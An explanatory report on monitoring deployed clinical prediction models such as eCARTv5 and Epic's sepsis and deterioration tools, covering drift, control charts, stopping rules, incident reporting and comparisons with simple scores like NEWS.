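# Monitoring deployed AI in clinical and other critical settings: comparison with a non-AI baseline and rules for stopping

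## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model and stop it?

Monitoring a deployed model means checking that its outputs are still good enough to act on, for as long as people act on them. A deployed model is a machine-learning model (a program whose rules come from past data) that plays a part in real decisions, such as which patient a doctor sees next. Developers test these models before use, but the results reflect the patients, equipment and habits at the time of testing. Hospitals then buy new scanners and change how they treat people. A model that was initially better than the old way of working can become worse than it, and staff may not notice because the outputs look the same as before.

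Someone has to be ready to switch the model off, and another method has to be ready to do its work. The non-AI baseline, a method without machine learning that does the same job, can often serve as this fallback. The hospital also compares the model with the baseline while the model is running.

Up to 5% of hospital inpatients deteriorate on the ward, and early treatment helps. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that uses 97 items from a patient's electronic record to estimate the chance that the patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses could instead use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. A hypothetical hospital that runs a model of this kind on its wards, with NEWS as the alternative, can serve as an example.

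### Once round the cycle

A cautious hospital starts in shadow mode, running the model on live patient data but hiding the outputs from staff so that they cannot affect anyone's care. The NHS chest X-ray project in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began this way. Radiologists worked as usual, and reviewers looked at the software's findings afterwards. Churpek and colleagues also ran their model silently. For 162,335 admissions, they compared the scores that the software produced live with scores that they calculated later from the finished record. The live scores ranked patients slightly less well, possibly because staff correct entries and backdate vital signs. Testing only on stored data would have missed this difference. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from 2026, cites a survey of the field that found no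 formal guidance on designing such trials.

Then the alerts go live. Nurses see them and respond, and for each patient the hospital stores what the model predicted and what happened, the ground truth. Software also calculates each patient's NEWS in the background, so the baseline now runs in shadow mode and the hospital can compare it with the model for every patient.

A model's performance varies from week to week even when nothing is wrong, so the hospital needs a way to tell a bad week from a real change. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) borrows the control chart from factories. The chart tracks a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses limits set around its normal range. The paper simulates a model that forecasts blood pressure and changes the link between patients' readings and their later blood pressure at the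 30th patient. The alarm came at the 35th. This detection delay of five patients is optimistic because each simulated outcome was available immediately. On a real ward, outcomes take time to arrive. Staff also check the chart repeatedly, which calls for a sequential test, a statistical test designed for repeated looks.

An alarm does not always require stopping the model. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator, and separates a warning threshold from a higher action threshold. A sudden, large change in a system that diagnoses or triages patients may justify immediate suspension, while a slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned adjustment. The stopping rule sets in advance what evidence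 is enough to suspend the model and who suspends it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar plans at Stanford Health Care, which list each system's measures, the dates for reviewing them, the person who must act and the action to take. The plans also cover ordinary software faults and whether clinicians and patients still benefit, because an accurate model can still be of no use to them.

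On the ward, stopping means that the model's alerts no longer reach the nurses, who go back to NEWS. The model can keep running in shadow mode while people look for the cause. If a laboratory feed broke, technicians repair it. If the model's risks are uniformly too high, a simple rescaling may be enough, and if clinical practice has changed, developers may have to retrain the model. A repaired model is in effect a new one, so it makes sense to test it in shadow mode before nurses see its alerts again. Some models never return to use. It is hard to say how often hospitals complete this cycle. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that call for clear ownership and rules for retirement, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

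### Measuring how good the alerts are

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the wards in a month and 50 of them deteriorate. The counts below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Model: alert | Model: no alert | NEWS: alert | NEWS: no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated (50) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Did not deteriorate (950) | 70 | 880 | 120 | 830 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alert, which is 30 of 50 (60%) for both methods. Specificity is the share of the other patients who do not set off an alert, which is 880 of 950 (93%) for the model and 830 of 950 (87%) for NEWS. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alerts that are for patients who deteriorate. It is 30 of 100 (30%) for the model and 30 of 150 (20%) for NEWS, so nurses who use the model find the same number of deteriorating patients while responding to 50 fewer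 false alerts.

At the moderate-risk thresholds that Churpek and colleagues used, the eCARTv5 model had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0%, compared with 49.7% and 5.4% for the NEWS points score. The model therefore gave about ten false alerts for each true one, and NEWS gave seventeen or eighteen.

Such figures depend on each method's threshold. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) compared a model with NEWS2, the current version of the points score, at a hospital in Wigan in northern England. They report a positive predictive value of 60% for the model's red alerts and 16% for NEWS2, with comparable sensitivity. But they had set the red threshold, a risk score of 80, to maximise positive predictive value. They estimate that a threshold of 20 would have put the model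 about level with NEWS2, so part of the gap reflects the choice of threshold.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk, and measuring it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across 1.77 million past admissions, eCARTv5 scored 0.834 and NEWS scored 0.766.

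Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should deteriorate. eCARTv5 was well calibrated at low scores but underestimated the risk at high ones. A model can rank patients very well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a thought experiment that takes a model's estimated probabilities that an ovarian tumour is malignant and divides them all by 100. The ranking, and so the AUROC, stays the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer now falls below the threshold for advanced surgery.

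They add that no AUROC value is enough to show that a model is worth using, because the AUROC doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is. A risk threshold does, by setting how many false alarms are acceptable for each true case. Surgeons who operate at a 10% risk of malignancy accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Similarly, a ward has to decide how many unnecessary trips a nurse should make to reach one patient in time.

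### What can change, and when it does harm

Statisticians sort drift by what has moved: the inputs, how common the outcome is, or the relation between the two.

A change in the inputs is known as covariate shift. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening model that nobody had touched. A software update to the mammography machine altered the brightness of the images, and the rate at which the system recalled women for further tests tripled. (Strictly, the same brightness now stood for different tissue, so the relation between image and cancer had moved too. Real cases seldom fit in one box.)

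The outcome can also become more or less common, as it does every flu season. This is called label shift. If deterioration on the invented wards fell from 50 patients in 1,000 to 25, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the model's positive predictive value would drop from 30% to about 17%. Nurses would find the alerts less trustworthy, even though the model could tell sick patients from stable ones as well as before. Rates can change this much within months. In Wigan, 6.2% of patients deteriorated in the training period, 1.9% in the next three months and 3.3% in the three after that. The training figure also included some emergency surgery that the later figures left out, so part of the fall comes from a changed definition, which is itself a common source of drift.

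Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Feng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adopts new guidelines for low blood pressure, after which the same readings and medicines lead to different results. Vaccination also caused concept drift during the COVID-19 pandemic, because it made an infection less likely to be fatal than it had been for patients in older data.

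Many changes in the data are harmless. If a ward starts to admit younger patients, and the model already estimates risk correctly for the young, its estimates stay correct. A change does harm when the model performs badly on the new patients, or when the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore propose a test that raises an alarm only when the model's error exceeds its original level by more than a tolerance set by the user, such as a ten-point fall in accuracy. An alarm for every change in the data would waste staff time and lead staff to ignore alarms.

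Whether a shift counts as harmless, though, depends on which measure one monitors. A sicker mix of patients can leave the model's ranking intact but push many more patients over the threshold, giving nurses more alerts to answer. Calibration is also more fragile than discrimination. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted 5.6% mortality, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the worsening calibration.

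A starker case is a model that forecasts hospital admissions from emergency departments. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained the model on data from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on data from the next six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting beds, the measure that matters to a bed manager, went from 0.04 to 7.42.

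### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Monitoring a deployed model can mean checking whether the data have changed, whether the model has become worse, or whether using it is now worse than doing without it. The answers can differ.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat the first two as separate statistical tests. One checks whether current data come from the same distribution as the data before launch. When it uses only inputs, it can run without waiting for outcomes, so it is useful as an early hint. The other compares the model's performance before launch, M₀, with its performance now, M₁. The model passes if M₀ − M₁ is no greater than a tolerance τ. This test needs the ground truth, which may arrive late or never.

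Neither test compares the model with the baseline. That comparison requires B₁, the performance of NEWS on today's patients, and a non-inferiority margin δ, the largest shortfall the hospital will accept. The hospital keeps using the model as long as B₁ − M₁ is no greater than δ.

In the invented wards described earlier, the model might still find 30 of the 50 sick patients but raise 100 false alerts instead of 70. It would be worse than before, but the nurses would still be better off with it than with NEWS, which raises 120. If the model raised 140, they would no longer be better off with it. The model could also lose its advantage without getting worse, if it stayed at 70 false alerts while the hospital improved how it takes vital signs and NEWS fell to 60 with the same sensitivity.

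The eCARTv5 study found a similar pattern when it scored an older version of the model, eCARTv2, on the same admissions. From 2009 to 2019, eCARTv2 had an AUROC of 0.767 and NEWS had 0.751. From 2020 to 2023, eCARTv2 rose to 0.786, but NEWS rose to 0.788. A monitor that compared the model only with its own past would have reported an improvement, even though the model had lost its lead over NEWS. The reversal was clearer in one of the three health systems, where eCARTv2 led by 0.789 to 0.775 in the older records but trailed by 0.734 to 0.768 among 8,036 admissions in 2023 and 2024. These results show that a lead over a simple score can disappear within a few years, although researchers calculated the rankings after the fact and the mix of hospitals and patients may explain part of the reversal. Nobody studied whether care suffered.

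Approval testing, however well done, can't settle the third question for later years. The eCARTv5 results, which supported the model's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration, describe patients up to 2024. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe any single validation as a snapshot and argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, which is usually not written down. Testing in more hospitals shows how performance varies from place to place, but it can't show how the model will perform in 2028, when patients, treatments and the standard of ordinary nursing may all be different. Nurses who act on an alert may also prevent the event it predicted, which complicates later evaluation. A hospital can still keep comparing the model with NEWS after deployment. As long as nurses record vital signs, software can calculate each patient's NEWS score and store it next to the model's score.

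## How have deployed clinical models failed, and who noticed?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure of the diagnosis while the illness is unfolding. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly put such tools into use without first testing them on their own patients.

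### A model that was weak from the start

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores Epic's sepsis model gave for 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and published the results in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if staff answered only the first alert for each patient, they would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

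The researchers also compared the model with ordinary care, using timely antibiotics as the sign that doctors had already recognised sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, the group an alert was most likely to help. That was about one such patient for every 38 hospital stays the model flagged.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release about the study, attributes the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic's developers counted a case as sepsis if a hospital had billed it as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. They dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a score could count as a correct prediction even if a doctor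 was already treating the patient for sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alerts. Raising the threshold does reduce false alerts, but the model would also have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it already missed, and its AUROC would not have changed.

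Results at other hospitals varied so widely that a good result in one was weak evidence of how the model would do in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same version in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

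### Nurses stopped the alerts

The hospital had already switched the alerts off once before the Michigan study appeared, for another reason. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported far more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts without using a statistical test. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says that the alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable" and that the nurses' reports led to the pause.

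Prompted by the complaints, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

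The study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate. The patients who remained were sicker than the surgical patients who had stayed away, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Cancelled surgery can explain the larger share of patients with alerts, but not the rise in total alerts. Even correct alerts can be a burden when every ward is short of staff. The usual response to a sepsis alert is also meant for bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with a virus.

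Nurses are well placed to notice false or excessive alerts because they have to go to the bedside for each one. Missed cases are harder for them to notice, since nothing appears on the screen when a model fails to flag a patient. At Michigan, the model had been missing two-thirds of sepsis cases before the pandemic, but it was stopped because of complaints about the number of alerts.

### What has become of the model

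Michigan later turned the alerts back on. All four health systems in the 2026 study, including Michigan, used the original model for live alerts until they switched to a second version, which Epic had released in 2022. Michigan switched in November 2024. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main differences. The second version learns from each hospital's own records instead of using the same fixed weights everywhere, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

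Wong and colleagues (2026) followed the second version through 227,091 patient encounters while the first version ran silently. The second version ranked patients better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When thresholds were set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, the second version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test.

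The model still produces many false alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers did not run a simple points score on the same patients or study whether using the model reduced deaths.

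The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently before either guided care, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### How common is decline?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of the 128 combinations, a frequently quoted figure. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination. In each simulation, they trained a model on one year of data, left it unchanged, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. They then divided its mean squared error at that date by its error at launch, so a result of 2 meant that the error had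 doubled.

The researchers deliberately chose data without sudden breaks, but some models still failed abruptly after a year of good results. On one dataset, a neural network failed this way while a simple linear model stayed accurate, so drift in the data alone could not explain the failure. In other cases, the error rose and fell with the seasons. A hospital that launched such a model in summer and checked it in winter might mistake a yearly cycle for permanent decline.

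The 91% figure is weak evidence about clinical tools, though. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at US airports, eleven share prices and two the weather. Only four came from health care, and those were used to predict how late outpatient examinations would run, not who was ill. The figure also counts every combination that became worse, whether or not it became too poor to use. A waiting-time forecast whose error has doubled may still be more useful than a receptionist's guess, but Vela and colleagues did not compare their models with any such baseline.

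Clinical risk models have held up better in at least one study. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis on older records from two German hospitals. They tested the models on later records, from 2018 to 2021 at a community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at a heart and diabetes centre. None of the six models showed a statistically significant change in AUROC from year to year, even during the pandemic. The AUROC for kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, was 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021.

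But at the same hospital the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the share who had sepsis stayed at 1.7%. This 45% increase in the alert rate was about as large as the jump in total alerts in the US hospitals in 2020, but it took three years. It began before COVID-19 and probably happened because patients' records were growing longer, which gave the model more data that could trigger an alert. Calibration also shifted for sepsis and delirium. The researchers found no significant loss of net benefit, a measure that credits true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, and concluded that the models remained useful.

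The stable AUROCs deserve some caution because the researchers simulated deployment with stored records and scored each patient at the end of the stay, when far more is known than when an early warning would help. They also labelled sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which can change with coding practice. Some models do decline in live use. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites one that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. Its positive predictive value fell over time as false positives increased. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often this happens across hospitals.

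### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report problems with medical devices to MAUDE, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Almost two-thirds of the reports concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. These two aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since their manufacturers may report more diligently and MAUDE doesn't record how often each device is used.

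The larger difficulty is what counts as a reportable event. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily made a mistake, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no single case shows this, so nobody has an incident to report. Drift also shows up only across many patients, so it goes unreported for the same reason.

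Some failures go unreported because doctors who find a triage tool useless may just ignore it without telling the manufacturer. The reports that are filed often lack information an investigator would need. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. Two were classified as deaths, but according to the reports themselves, the deaths had nothing to do with the device.

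Low counts of adverse event reports are therefore weak evidence that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found such reports for 5.2% of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for devices without AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a separate analysis of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Because those percentages cover only the reports that people chose to file, they can't be converted into a risk per patient.

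Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, are a second source of evidence on failures. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. They also searched for warning signs in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found none in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Problems with how people used a device were among the factors most strongly linked to recall, but the estimate is very uncertain because there were so few recalls.

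Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly different list and counted 182 recall events for 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of them. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that took the same regulatory route. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. This suggests that many faults were present at launch and that better testing could have found them. Later decline may still be common, since a slow loss of accuracy is much less likely than a sudden fault to lead to a recall.

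### Which failures could monitoring have caught?

The 2020 surge in sepsis alerts could have been detected without knowing which patients had sepsis. The weekly counts from the 24 hospitals show how early this was possible.

| Week starting, days after first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
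| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

Over the nine weeks ending with the week of the first case, the share averaged 9.1%, with a standard deviation (the typical week-to-week variation) of 0.4 points. A common type of control chart sets its upper limit three standard deviations above the average, which here is about 10.3%. The share passed that limit in the week starting on day 7, when the number of alerts still looked normal. An alarm at the end of that week would have come one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. A single hospital's figures vary more than the total for 24 hospitals, so its alarm might have come later. Staff would also have learned from the alarm only that something had changed, and would still have had to check whether the alerts were right.

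The same chart could have shown the slow rise in alerts at the German community hospital. The fall in the Veterans Health Administration model's positive predictive value is harder to detect, because someone has to determine which flagged patients became ill.

The Epic model's poor ranking at Michigan was a different kind of failure because it was already present in the 2018–2019 data. A monitor that compared the model with its own performance at launch would have treated 0.63 as normal and raised no alarm. A trial in shadow mode could have exposed the problem before any nurse saw an alert, provided that the hospital used its own definition of sepsis and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. A continuing comparison with ordinary care could also have exposed it, by showing how few patients the model identified before their doctors did. Either check would have required the hospital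 to look for sepsis in patients who had set off no alert, since the 1,709 missed cases were among them.

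## What should the model be compared with?

Epic's sepsis model could have matched its past results at Michigan every month and still been a poor tool, so a hospital needs to compare a model with something other than the model's past results. The hospital has five main options.

| Reference | What the comparison can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own past performance | Whether the model has become worse | A model that was never good enough |
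| A frozen earlier version of the model | Whether updates have helped | A simpler method that beats every version |
| A simple score calculated in parallel | Whether the model picks out patients better than a method without AI | Whether acting on the alerts helps anyone |
| Ordinary human practice | Whether the model adds to what staff already know | Little, if staff judge patients without seeing the alerts, which is hard to arrange |
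| Patients treated without the model at the same time | Whether using the model changes outcomes | Whether the model or the response to it made the difference |

Comparing a model with its past performance or earlier versions can help trace a fault, but neither is a non-AI baseline because both come from machine learning.

### Comparing a model with itself

A hospital can easily compare a model with its own past results because it already has the figures from launch. But those figures come from different patients, so a seasonal change in who is admitted can look like a decline in the model's performance.

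A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping a frozen earlier version running silently, so that both versions score the same patients. But the result then depends on how good the old version was. In past admissions at one of the three health systems that Churpek and colleagues studied, NEWS ranked patients better than eCARTv2 did (0.808 versus 0.754). An update that reached 0.79 would have looked like clear progress over eCARTv2 but would still have ranked patients less well than NEWS.

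The hospital also has to decide which version to freeze. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic model. To pass, an update had to be shown to have sensitivity and specificity no more than five points below the reference, with at least one of them higher. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the test compared each update only with the version before it, these updates kept passing, and the final model was significantly worse than the original on both measures. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

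Comparing every update with the original version limits the decline in performance but allows later gains to be lost. In a second simulation, where the proposed models first improved and then rose and fell, this policy did about as badly as approving every update. The researchers instead required each update to match every version approved so far. This controlled bio-creep in the simulations, which mostly assumed that the patient population stayed the same. But comparing the versions only with one another cannot show whether all of them are worse than a points score.

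### Baselines without AI

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for British doctors, introduced NEWS in 2012 so that hospitals would score patients the same way. Nurses measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Each abnormal value adds points, and so does a need for extra oxygen. For example, a patient scores 5 with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% (1), a heart rate of 105 (1), a temperature of 38.5°C (1) and everything else normal. The maximum is 20. A score of 5 usually marks moderate risk and 7 high risk.

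Experts chose the score's measurements based on clinical experience, and the score leaves out age, frailty and blood tests, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Like the models, it gives many more false alerts than true ones.

It is not certain that using NEWS saves lives. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined eleven studies and found that the odds of dying in hospital were 21% lower where staff used the score, with a 95% interval of 6% to 34%. They had low confidence in this result because 17 of the 20 studies in their review only compared a period before NEWS with a period after it. Still, the baseline has to be what the hospital would use if it switched the model off, even if that is not excellent.

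The best simple score can depend on the patients. Covino, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, tested five scores on 50,645 Italian patients. NEWS was best at ranking patients by risk, though it did so only fairly well, while the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score had better calibration and a higher positive predictive value. A ward for very old patients might reasonably choose the latter as its baseline.

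Ordinary human practice is harder to measure because nurses and doctors don't record a risk estimate for every patient. Researchers have to infer what staff knew from their actions, as the Michigan team did using the timing of antibiotics. Once staff see the alerts, their decisions no longer show what they would have noticed unaided. A hospital that wants this baseline should collect it while the model is in shadow mode, or on wards that don't receive the alerts.

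Wards without alerts can also be a concurrent comparison group. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without a machine-learning system that analyses nurses' notes. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it. Both groups were in hospital over the same period, so a bad flu season could not by itself explain the difference.

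Not every hospital can randomise wards in this way. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which software generated alerts for two groups but sent them to staff for only one. The researchers could identify high-risk patients the same way in both groups, although they had not assigned patients at random. A hospital that plans to use a tool everywhere can instead introduce it ward by ward in random order, so the wards still waiting serve as the comparison. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of electronic sepsis screening that used this design, known as a stepped wedge.

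### Six scores on the same patients

The largest direct test of the Epic Deterioration Index against simple scores comes from Yale. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores across 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 stays (4.6%), the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. Three scores were commercial AI products: eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which is from the same company as the sepsis model. The other three were simple scores: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS).

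| Score | Type | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Stays with deterioration caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | AI | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

The last two columns use moderate-risk thresholds, which the researchers chose to give each score roughly the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5. eCARTv5 caught almost as many deteriorating patients as NEWS and raised alerts in 41,540 fewer stays. The Epic index raised alerts in 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorating patients. It would have looked like an improvement if the researchers had compared it only with MEWS, a weaker baseline, because it had a higher AUROC than MEWS and caught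 nearly as many patients with about 10,000 fewer alerts.

Scoring the same patients with both methods also helps explain differences between hospitals. The Epic index had an AUROC of 0.856 at one hospital and 0.727 at another. The AUROC for NEWS also fell, from 0.870 to 0.784, so the second hospital's patients were probably harder to rank by any method. But the gap between the two scores grew from 0.014 to 0.057, and that increase still needs explaining.

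A hospital with a fixed number of nurses may prefer to compare systems at the same number of alerts and count the patients each one finds. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) did this for five simple scores across 1.5 million hospital stays by plotting the share of patients each score flagged against the share of deaths it caught. A NEWS of 8 or more flagged 16% of patients and caught 72% to 74% of those who died. qSOFA, a short sepsis score, flagged 13% to 16% but caught only 59% to 63%.

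Whether two methods raise the same number of alerts depends on whether the hospital counts flagged observations or flagged patients. At the high-risk thresholds in the Yale study, NEWS and the Epic index each flagged 1.8% of all observations, and NEWS caught 31.5% of the observations that came within 24 hours of a deterioration, compared with 24.2% for the Epic index. But NEWS flagged 51,491 stays at some point and the Epic index only 37,996, so part of NEWS's advantage came from alerting staff to more patients. If nurses respond only to the first alert for each patient, the hospital should set the thresholds so that both methods flag the same number of patients. It should set them on older data and keep them fixed during the comparison, because adjusting them afterwards can favour either method.

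The study has some weaknesses. Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on eCART, and Edelson also owns shares in AgileMD, which Churpek and colleagues list as an affiliation. The researchers calculated eCARTv5 and the points scores from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores were produced live. In the earlier test of live scoring, eCARTv5 did slightly better on stored records than live, and the same effect could explain some of the small gap between NEWS and the Epic index. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores, which may have influenced whom they moved to intensive care, but this is less of a worry because the results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts.

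By contrast, the Epic index appeared to perform better than NEWS in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, although they defined deterioration differently. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team, specialists who come to the bedside when a patient gets worse. Edelson and colleagues note that this could favour the Epic index if staff made those calls because they had seen its score.

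*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Epic index and found an AUROC of 0.79, very close to the 0.80 from Epic's own figures. Two-thirds of the 542,983 patients came from the Yale study, so this is only partly independent evidence and doesn't settle the matter. It does show that a product can perform about as well as its maker reports and still perform worse than a points score in the hospitals where researchers compared the two.

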